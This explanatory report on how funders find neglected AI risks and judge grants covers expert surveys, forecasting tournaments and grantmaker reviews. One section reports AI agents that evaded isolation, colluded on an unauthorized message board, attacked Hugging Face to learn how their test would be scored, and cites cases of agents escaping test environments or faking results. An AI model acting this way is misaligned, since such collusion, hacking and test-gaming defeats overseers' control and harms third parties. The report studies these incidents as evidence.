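The number of experts is a poor measure of how much attention gradual disempowerment gets. By that measure it is no more neglected than misalignment, but the category also covers people who feel powerless or think less for themselves because they delegate decisions to AI. A psychologist who studies workers' dependence on software could reasonably claim expertise in the category without having considered what happens to democracy when a state no longer needs its citizens' labour. The MIT list had a row for the loss of human agency in 2024,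 before Kulveit's paper appeared, but the row didn't contain the paper's argument.

Confirmation is still useful. If 23.5% of a large international panel put power centralisation among their three main concerns, a funder knows that the worry extends beyond a few essayists in its own circle. This adds less if the experts didn't reach their views independently. Saeri's team used Kulveit's paper to help explain why some risks would persist despite mitigations, so at least some of the experts had probably read similar arguments.

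The four histories don't show that individuals are better than surveys at finding risks. All four were chosen because the risks later gained attention, which leaves out every alarming essay about a risk that never did. Suppose individuals raise 200 dangers and four later become prominent, while surveys produce 20 and one does. A funder who picked a danger at random would have a 2% chance of success with the individuals' list and a 5% chance with the surveys'. A fair comparison would start with everything people were worried about in, say, 2015, including the worries that faded.

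Open Philanthropy's investigation from that year provides a very short list of this kind: loss of control, misuse, unemployment, and the legal and moral standing of AI systems. All four are still concerns, but a weakness of the study is that it examined the last two only briefly. Attention is also a poor measure of whether a risk is real. Funders can create attention by paying people to study a risk, and a risk that nobody paid to study could be just as serious.

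### What happened to the gaps named in 2024

Todd's post allows a slightly fairer test because it named gaps before anyone could know which would attract money. It wasn't a formal survey, however. Todd summarised the views of people he didn't name, and most of his conversations with them took place around two events for people concerned with existential and catastrophic risks. He also thought the field was allocating its resources better than before, which made neglected work harder to find.

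He still listed several gaps. Besides misuse and concentration of power, he reported that very little work addressed problems that would remain even if AI systems were aligned, such as how to deploy a powerful system safely. The most common concrete proposal was to start organisations that use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making. He warned that most areas of work on these problems couldn't yet absorb many people, so a funder couldn't simply move a large budget into them.

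In a comment, Chris Leong objected that most attempts to prevent a concentration of power would do more harm than good, because they would spread dangerous technology to people who can't be stopped from misusing it. This is a strong objection to giving everyone access to the most powerful models, but it doesn't apply to every project. For example, a test that reveals whether a company's leaders have secretly made a model loyal to themselves would limit their power without giving the model to anyone else.

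The record since then is mixed:

| What Todd reported in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Too little attention to misuse | Coefficient's biosecurity commitments rose from $30M in 2024 to over $150M in 2026; OpenAI committed $1B to cyberdefence |
| Too little attention to concentration of power | No published total; none of Founders Pledge's five AI grants in early 2026 was aimed directly at it |
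| Little work on problems that remain if AI is aligned | Macroscopic Ventures funds AI welfare among other causes; no total for the rest |
| Funding too dependent on Open Philanthropy | Its estimated share is falling from about three quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026 |

Funding to prevent misuse is the clearest change, but it doesn't show that the post persuaded anyone. AI models became much better at hacking over the same period, which would have attracted money anyway. Biosecurity funding also covers threats that have nothing to do with AI. Funders may be making grants on concentration of power that don't appear under that name, so the lack of a total is weak evidence that the gap is still open. A funder could settle this by asking Coefficient and Longview what they have spent.

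Nuclear security shows why a known gap may stay open. Todd cited it as an area with only about $30 million of philanthropic funding. A reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't double that, since the sum would barely affect its budget. Todd replied that AI safety and the worst biological risks were probably still more pressing, and that small grants in an unfamiliar area take staff time that could go to larger grants elsewhere. He thought nuclear security would suit a medium-sized donor who wanted to specialise.

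This helps explain Todd's strongest claim about money, that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as $1 billion added to Open Philanthropy. Robi Rahman replied that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy were choosing its grants very inefficiently. Todd answered that the community had perhaps $20 billion to allocate, so if a second large funder's ideas improved later decisions by 10%, that alone would be worth $2 billion.

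He added that $1 billion was only 5% of Open Philanthropy's capital, so the new foundation would need to find one overlooked grant for every 20 that Open Philanthropy made, each twice as good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that it would have to do this consistently and with low overheads. Open Philanthropy might also leave some projects for the new foundation to fund, in which case the new money would partly replace Open Philanthropy's. Todd agreed that this would reduce the difference between them. The case for a second funder is therefore strongest if it looks in places where the first has no staff.

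### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

All these cases were chosen in hindsight, which makes it easy to pick examples that fit. A ranking published before an event is a better test. In their final ratings, given in November 2025, the Delphi experts didn't place multi-agent risks among the five most severe risks or the five most often named as a top concern. Multi-agent risks also weren't among the five that experts thought would still have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe despite mitigations.

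Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated through an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how an automated program would score the agents' test. METR warns that its data missed a small part of the activity, and that it had to rely on AI agents, which are often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

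This looks like a failure of the ranking. The attack also surprised a member of the investigating team, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. But some Delphi participants had described something similar in their comments. One was less worried about a single powerful system than about "many interoperating agents optimizing jointly" faster than people could oversee them. Another asked who could audit 100 or 200 linked agents. The comments would have given a funder a better warning than the scores alone.

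Other methods had also pointed towards the gap. Specialists in the IAPS survey had rated research on interactions between AI systems highly, and the MIT group and Hung's team had shown how rarely frameworks and federal documents mentioned the risk. These results suggest that the maps worked better than the severity ranking, but a single attack isn't enough to establish that.

First, the ranking reflected experts' estimates of how much harm each risk would do by 2030, and nothing METR describes comes close to a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. A risk can produce frequent, alarming incidents and still be less likely than others to cause a catastrophe.

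The attack also fits several categories. The agents colluded, which is a multi-agent risk. They tried to cheat on a test, which is a form of misalignment, and they hacked into another organisation, which shows a dangerous capability. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average severity in the study. One Delphi participant had argued that multi-agent systems mostly make other risks worse and are hardly a separate risk. Someone who agreed could have rated multi-agent risks low and still expected the attack.

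Two weeks after the attack, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the Delphi results alongside it and reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI either acquiring dangerous weapons skills or doing harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. The comparison makes the attack look like support for the top of the ranking. The wording also makes the estimate sound more specific than it was, because the study's definition of a catastrophe didn't require any deaths.

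A third problem is that people choose which risk to check after seeing what happened. Suppose each of the 24 risks has a 10% chance of producing a dramatic incident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 19 risks outside the top five produces one is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. So in most years a critic could find apparent evidence that the experts had ranked some risk too low, even if their ranking was perfect.

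Even without this problem, one event should change a funder's view only a little. Suppose a funder thinks two rankings are equally likely to be right. One implies a 60% chance of a serious multi-agent incident by mid-2026, and the other implies 40%. After the attack, the funder should think the first ranking is 60% likely to be right. It would take eight independent incidents like this one to make the funder 95% confident. Incidents at the same company, involving similar models and the same kind of test, would be much weaker evidence.

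A longer record would be a better test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Two people who didn't know the Delphi ranking could sort these cases by risk and estimate the harm in each. This would show whether the low-ranked risks are causing more harm than the experts expected. It wouldn't test forecasts of rare catastrophes, and companies choose which incidents to disclose.

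### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts are easier to score than rankings because they give a probability and a date. The largest relevant test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute between June and October 2022. The institute paid 169 experts and superforecasters to make accurate forecasts and share their best arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

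By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI performance, and both groups had underestimated progress on all of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
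| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every question. On average, each result was about three times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives about 65, but that overstates the evidence because progress in language models contributed to all four results, which makes them closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. The average ratio is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the speed of AI progress, but it is not large enough to justify ignoring the superforecasters.

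An error of this size can change a funding decision. Suppose that in 2022 a funder could have spent $1 million on preparations that would be worth $20 million if AI reached the olympiad standard by July 2025, and nothing otherwise. The grant would be worthwhile if the chance of that was above 5%. The preparations' expected value was $1.72 million using the experts' forecast but $460,000 using the superforecasters', so a funder who trusted the superforecasters because they had the best general record would have turned the grant down.

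Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. So the AI results aren't a good reason for funders to assume that every technology will arrive sooner than forecasters expect.

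Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A funder can extend the trend with little effort, then ask forecasters to explain why they expect something different.

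The institute has since started surveying a new panel of experts about AI. It concluded in 2026 that the panel's median member, too, appears to underestimate progress. If so, funders who use such forecasts may be planning for slower change than will occur. They would then overvalue a programme that trains researchers for five years and undervalue work that is useful within a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a funder can't use the olympiad result to choose between the experts' high estimates of extinction risk and the superforecasters' low ones. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

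## How have funders' choices been evaluated?

A funder can notice a neglected risk early and still waste its money on it. There are four ways to judge its choices. Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to a group that will build tests for manipulation by AI models:

- **Reasoning:** did the foundation weigh the evidence sensibly, including the evidence against the grant?
- **Calibration:** when its staff gave events a 70% chance, did about 70% of them happen?
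- **Results:** did the group build the tests, and did anyone use them?
- **Added value:** did the money do more good than it would have done elsewhere, and did it cause anything that wouldn't have happened anyway?

A grant can do well by one measure and badly by another. A careless choice may succeed by luck, and a funded group may do everything it promised but make little difference because a company would have built the same tests a month later.

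### When the catastrophe may never happen

Added value is the hardest to measure, especially for risks that may never occur. Suppose a programme either halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%, or does nothing, and an observer thinks these equally likely. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the observer should be only about 53% confident that the programme works, because the chance of 20 such years is 90% if it works and 82% if it does nothing.

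Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental work, where funders can measure water quality or carbon emissions. Funders of work on extreme AI risks have to use indirect signs of success, and which signs they choose depends on what they already believe about the danger.

People sometimes disagree about whether a grant did good or harm. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI argue that it helped the company succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over the company's approach to safety. The first claim weakens the second, because a company that could easily have replaced the money had less reason to offer influence in return. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, closed one of its core programmes partly because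 the programme might have been speeding up AI progress.

### Reviews of grantmakers

Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and recommends where to give. Since 2023 it has reviewed some of the evaluators and grantmakers it relies on. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* describes how its researchers do this. They request information, identify the questions their decision depends on most, ask the evaluator and outside experts to comment on them, and investigate until they can justify a conclusion. In 2025 they spent about 20 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

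These reviews mostly test reasoning, which doesn't require waiting for results. In 2025 the researchers examined the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. They applied the assumptions from one of its recent evaluations to its evaluation of the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation then looked about as cost-effective as the charities the institute recommended, although the estimate was very uncertain. Partly for this reason, Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the institute yet. A reviewer could check an AI funder in the same way, by applying the assumptions behind a successful application to one that the funder rejected.

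Reviews can also change what a grantmaker does. Animal Charity Evaluators said in a comment on *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* that it had adjusted one of its grant programmes after Giving What We Can's 2023 review. The programme met the standard in 2024, though the organisation's charity recommendations did not.

The evidence on catastrophic risks is thinner. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, run by the grantmaking organisation EA Funds. Giving What We Can also began to rely on Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund that year. It disclosed a conflict of interest, as it had initiated the Longview fund in 2022 and written its publicity. Its researchers had little expertise in the field and limited access to information, partly because the Long-Term Future Fund was not designed for such a review. They knew of no clearly better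 option for donors, but this does not show that the funds' grants had reduced any risk.

*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed a second review of both funds among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but both funds are now closing. According to the organization's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that has a new team and a different scope, so the old verdict no longer applies. Of eight evaluators approached for a review in 2026, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready.

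Giving What We Can expects results on the nuclear fund by December and plans to review the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. It will hold back at least part of the donations that arrive from October 2026 until the later reviews are complete, because it prefers a delay to a less informed grant. This is reasonable if good projects can wait a few months, but some AI projects may not be able to.

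### What happened to 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's earlier grants have had a separate review, which tested their results. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at grants from two rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019. The recipients had therefore had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and judged the other 23 mainly from brief internet searches:

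| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30–40%, but in his table 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 41% of the money. The true rate could be much higher. If the six grants he had very little information about all succeeded, the successful share of the money would be 76%. Sempere followed up some of the grants and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

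The standard of success was also fairly low. One grant gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he notes that the videos' value probably depends on whether they lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which is hard to measure. To evaluate a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, Sempere relied partly on the organiser's account.

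Even an accurate success rate would be a poor measure of a fund that takes risks. If nine out of ten grants fail but the other starts an important line of research, the result may be better than ten modest successes. Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

His most useful finding for funders seeking neglected risks may be that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. A funder could raise its success rate by supporting only such people. But, like a preference for "shovel-ready" grants, this would steer it away from the most neglected areas, so a high success rate could be a sign that a funder is overlooking them.

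### How well grantmakers predict results

Sempere had to guess what the fund had expected from each grant. Open Philanthropy's staff often write their expectations as probabilities before making a grant, so their calibration can be tested. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed these forecasts across all the organisation's causes. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of the 1,345 ready for scoring, 743 had been scored as true or false.

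Staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were most confident. Events they considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Staff made only eight such forecasts, but if five came true, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the eight events were unrelated, someone who was right to be 95% sure of each would see five or fewer happen less than 1% of the time.

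The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.250 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. It breaks down roughly as follows:

0.217 = 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

The 0.250 is the score of someone who knew only that about half of the events would happen. The 0.037 is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration. Perfect forecasts would have had a resolution of 0.250, so staff achieved about 15% of the maximum. They knew fairly well how uncertain they were but weren't very good at telling which grants would reach their milestones. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and doubts whether better ones would be worth the extra time.

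These results could look better than they should. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could resolve ambiguous cases in their own favour. Unscored forecasts may also differ from scored ones, because staff often wait until a grant comes up for renewal to score its forecasts.

A bigger limitation is what staff chose to predict. They typically predicted, for example, that a grantee would hire analysts within three months, or that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. The second is partly a prediction of the funder's own opinion. About half of the forecasts covered two years or less, and none of the published examples concerned whether a grant had made a catastrophe less likely. Staff could therefore make accurate forecasts about a project even if it was useless.

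GiveWell did a similar check on its grants. Of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results by the time of the review. It considered its score reasonable but concluded that its forecasting needed a lot of work. Forecasting can be difficult even for a funder with much better data on results than AI funders have.

### The Future Fund's comparison

The FTX Future Fund (2022) came closest to comparing different ways of finding projects. It began in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and described its main aim for the year as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments in three ways:

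| Method | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting by more than 100 outsiders | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 60 |
| Open call with over 1,700 applications | 69 | $26M | $377,000 | 15 |
| Chosen by the fund's own staff | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 1 |

Staff were most enthusiastic about regranting. They thought they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of these opportunities, and that the grants were about as good as those found in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. But a commenter asked whether the fund had counted the regrantors' time when it compared the value of its methods. If regranting only moved the work to outsiders, it saved less time than it seemed to.

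The open call disappointed the fund because few founders from outside its usual circles applied. Most of the applications it wanted came from effective altruists or people already working in its areas of interest. However, applicants had only three weeks, and one commenter pointed out that someone with a full-time job and no ties to the community would struggle to develop a good proposal in that time. The short deadline may explain the shortage of outside applicants better than the open-call format does.

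Staff had expected the best of their own grants to attract funding anyway, and their experience seemed to support this. Those grants received more than half of the money. If the staff were right, much of that $73 million may have added little, even though the projects were good. Regranting looks better on this measure because it found projects the staff hadn't heard of, though another funder might have found them.

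The staff also estimated that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving special weight to the regrantor's opinion. The other 20%, or roughly $6 million, would be especially interesting to follow up, because the results could show whether regrantors saw merit that staff missed or funded work that staff would have been right to reject.

All these findings were impressions formed within four months. The fund planned a more systematic review of regranting after October 2022. Readers suggested better tests, such as comparing applications just above and just below the cut-off, or deciding some borderline cases at random. The fund had already assigned people partly at random either to control a budget or only to recommend grants, so it could have compared those two groups properly. The programme ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and no such review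 seems to have followed.

Even a careful review would have had trouble detecting modest differences. With 168 regrants and 69 grants from the open call, it could reliably have detected only a gap in success rates of about 20 percentage points or more. To detect a difference between 40% and 50%, a funder would need almost 400 grants in each group. A few very successful grants could also matter more than the average, which would make the comparison even harder.

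### Reviews of one funder and comparisons of methods

Most of this evidence comes from reviews of individual funders:

| Evaluation | Main test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Reasoning | Mostly one evaluator at a time, with some comparison between funds in the same field |
| Sempere | Results | One fund's grants against what it seemed to expect |
| Prieto | Calibration | One funder's forecasts against what happened |
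| FTX Future Fund | Staff impressions of results and added value | Three ways of finding grants |

Only the Future Fund compared methods, and it compared ways of finding projects, not ways of deciding which risks deserve money. None of the four evaluations tested whether a funder does better by scoring neglectedness, surveying experts or writing scenarios. One funder's good record isn't enough to show that its method is better, because its success may come from talented staff or a good year for applications.

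The blind test suggested earlier for scenario workshops could also compare several methods. A funder might give three teams a month to name ten gaps each, with each team using a different method. The funder would learn which method found gaps that the others missed, but not whether the resulting grants reduced any risk.

### Dependence on one large funder

Even the reviews of single funders may be less independent than they look, because many people in the field depend on the same funders. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this danger when it appeals for more donors, writing that "others can correct our blind spots and make new bets".

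Coefficient also estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants on AI safety. This is Coefficient's own estimate of added value, and it partly reflects good projects that Good Ventures has chosen not to fund. Coefficient already knows about those projects, so they aren't blind spots. It advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and security. If they mostly follow its recommendations, they can fill gaps it has identified but are unlikely to find others.

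The main argument for a large funder is that it can hire specialists, pay for expensive projects and avoid funding the same work twice. But relying on one funder exposes many organisations to that donor's mistakes or misfortunes. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal around FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as evidence of this danger, and suggest that a broader base of donors might make the field more resilient.

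Smaller funds don't necessarily solve the problem. In a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, Bergal wrote that the fund's giving had grown so much in 2021 that small donors probably couldn't sustain it, so the fund would rely mainly on larger funders. A fund in that position can still make independent choices, but it has a reason to avoid ones its main backers would dislike.

### Shared assumptions and conflicts of interest

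Funders also tend to consult people who think as they do. Even Giving What We Can, which reviews grantmakers, chose its three broad causes partly on the basis of research by a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. Its reviews can reveal that a fund reasons badly within a cause, but they are less likely to reveal that everyone has divided up the causes wrongly.

Shared assumptions can also affect how success is measured. One forecast in Prieto's study gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. This is a practical way to judge technical research, but if the expert and the funder share a mistaken view of the danger, the grant will pass the test and the mistake will go unnoticed.

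Campos and Schiff describe deep disputes within the field over whether to pause AI development, how hard alignment is, and whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. A funder can therefore find serious critics within the field, but it has to look further for people who would question assumptions that both sides share, such as the belief that technical research is the main route to safety.

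Campos and Schiff compare the close ties between AI safety advocates and AI developers to friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. They argue that these ties may discourage funders from supporting work that is hostile to the industry. But the ties also helped persuade the heads of leading AI companies to sign a public statement in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Campaigners without contacts at the companies would probably have found that harder.

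The usual remedies are disclosure and recusal, and both have drawbacks. Sempere left out five grants, which removed about a fifth of the money from his review. In a small field, the people who know a project best are often friends, colleagues or former employees of those who run it. A funder could ask them for facts and let someone else judge the project.

### Secrecy and deference

Some of the evidence outsiders would need to evaluate funders' choices is private. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors because privacy allows these funds to support risky, ambitious or confidential projects. Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private because a mistaken one could hurt a person who had taken a sensible risk. The FTX Future Fund didn't publish a list of its regrantors. Commenters argued that a list would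 have brought the regrantors floods of requests and flattery, though one conceded that secrecy could lead to favouritism and too little accountability.

These reasons justify withholding some details, but not all. A fund can publish how much it gave for work on each kind of risk without naming recipients. One commenter suggested that regrantors could describe anonymously what they were looking for and attach an application form. A funder could also let an outside reviewer read a random sample of confidential files and publish only the overall findings.

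Without such evidence, donors have to defer to others. A donor may trust an adviser, who trusts a fund, whose staff trust a technical expert. If each of those three judgements is independently right 80% of the time, all three will be right only about half the time. That may still be better than the donor could do alone in an evening. Deference also saves a lot of work, since one 20-day review can inform thousands of donors. But those donors aren't checking the fund independently, so an error in the review affects them all.

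### Has money for forecasting improved decisions?

In 2026, a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum about forecasting, a method that funders themselves use, also touched on secrecy and dependence on a few funders. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting research groups, platforms, tournaments and software. The forecaster could point to hens freed from cages and lives saved by malaria nets as results of other spending, but not to decisions that forecasts had clearly improved.

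The author mainly argued that a funder that makes risky grants also has to stop making them when they don't work. Some early grants for forecasting may have been sensible because the benefits could have been enormous. But the author suspected that the grants continued because forecasting had become part of the community's culture. People enjoy it as a game and can easily believe that they are improving the world by playing.

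A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, Open Philanthropy's announcement of its forecasting programme, had already made this complaint, calling the public impact of the platforms Metaculus and INFER underwhelming for their cost. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, has written an essay called *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. The Swift Centre is a forecasting group that started with $2 million from the Future Fund's regranting programme.

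The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, after declaring an obvious conflict of interest, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that much of the institute's influence is confidential. According to the chief executive, the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and has advised senior American national security officials. The chief executive argued that it is fair to compare the institute with think tanks and organisations that publish data, since their effects are also spread out and hard to measure.

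The best public example comes from Open Philanthropy's search for gaps. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and that progress on those tests would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. According to the chief executive, these predictions partly inspired Open Philanthropy to call for proposals for better tests. Open Philanthropy cited the tournament in its announcement, which is some evidence that the tournament influenced the decision, but doesn't show whether the funder would have issued the call anyway, perhaps a few months later.

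The chief executive conceded that the forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress, that the institute had not yet identified which forecasters to trust on the subject, and that its conditional forecasts didn't always match what decision-makers needed. The chief executive was unsure whether the research would have enough impact in future, but expected AI systems to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

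Critics of the reply argued that influence isn't always beneficial. One thought that the companies' safety policies were poor, and that advice based on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made them worse. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Another critic thought nearly all of the reply was about AI, and argued that forecasting should have to compete with other AI safety work for funding. The chief executive broadly accepted this.

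The evidence for the confidential benefits remains hard to check because the institute has mainly shown the details to its own funders. They know more than outsiders do, but when they judge how valuable the work was, they are also judging their own decision to pay for it. A reviewer who had never funded forecasting could read the same files under a confidentiality agreement.

Some participants tried to make the question more precise. In *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, a discussion attached to a forum poll, one participant asked what threshold or examples would count as enough impact. Another, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, proposed estimating what share of an organisation's budget is informed by forecasts and how much the forecasts improve that spending. The original essayist distrusts calculations that multiply a small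 percentage by a large sum, because people estimate small percentages badly. The reply was that an organisation can look up a share of its budget.

The essay's $100 million is about 6% of the $1.8 billion that major funders were expected to give for AI safety in 2026. By a rough calculation, forecasts would repay that cost if they made a single year of giving 6% more effective, assuming the $100 million would otherwise have done as much good per dollar as the rest. If they improved only a tenth of the grants, those grants would have to become more than 50% better.

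Funders could directly measure part of the effect that forecasts have on their grants. Before reading a forecast, a grantmaker could record which projects they would support and how much they would give each one, then decide again after reading it. If the choices rarely changed, the forecasts had little influence on grants, however accurate they were. If the choices often changed, the funder could ask independent reviewers to compare the two lists without knowing which came first.
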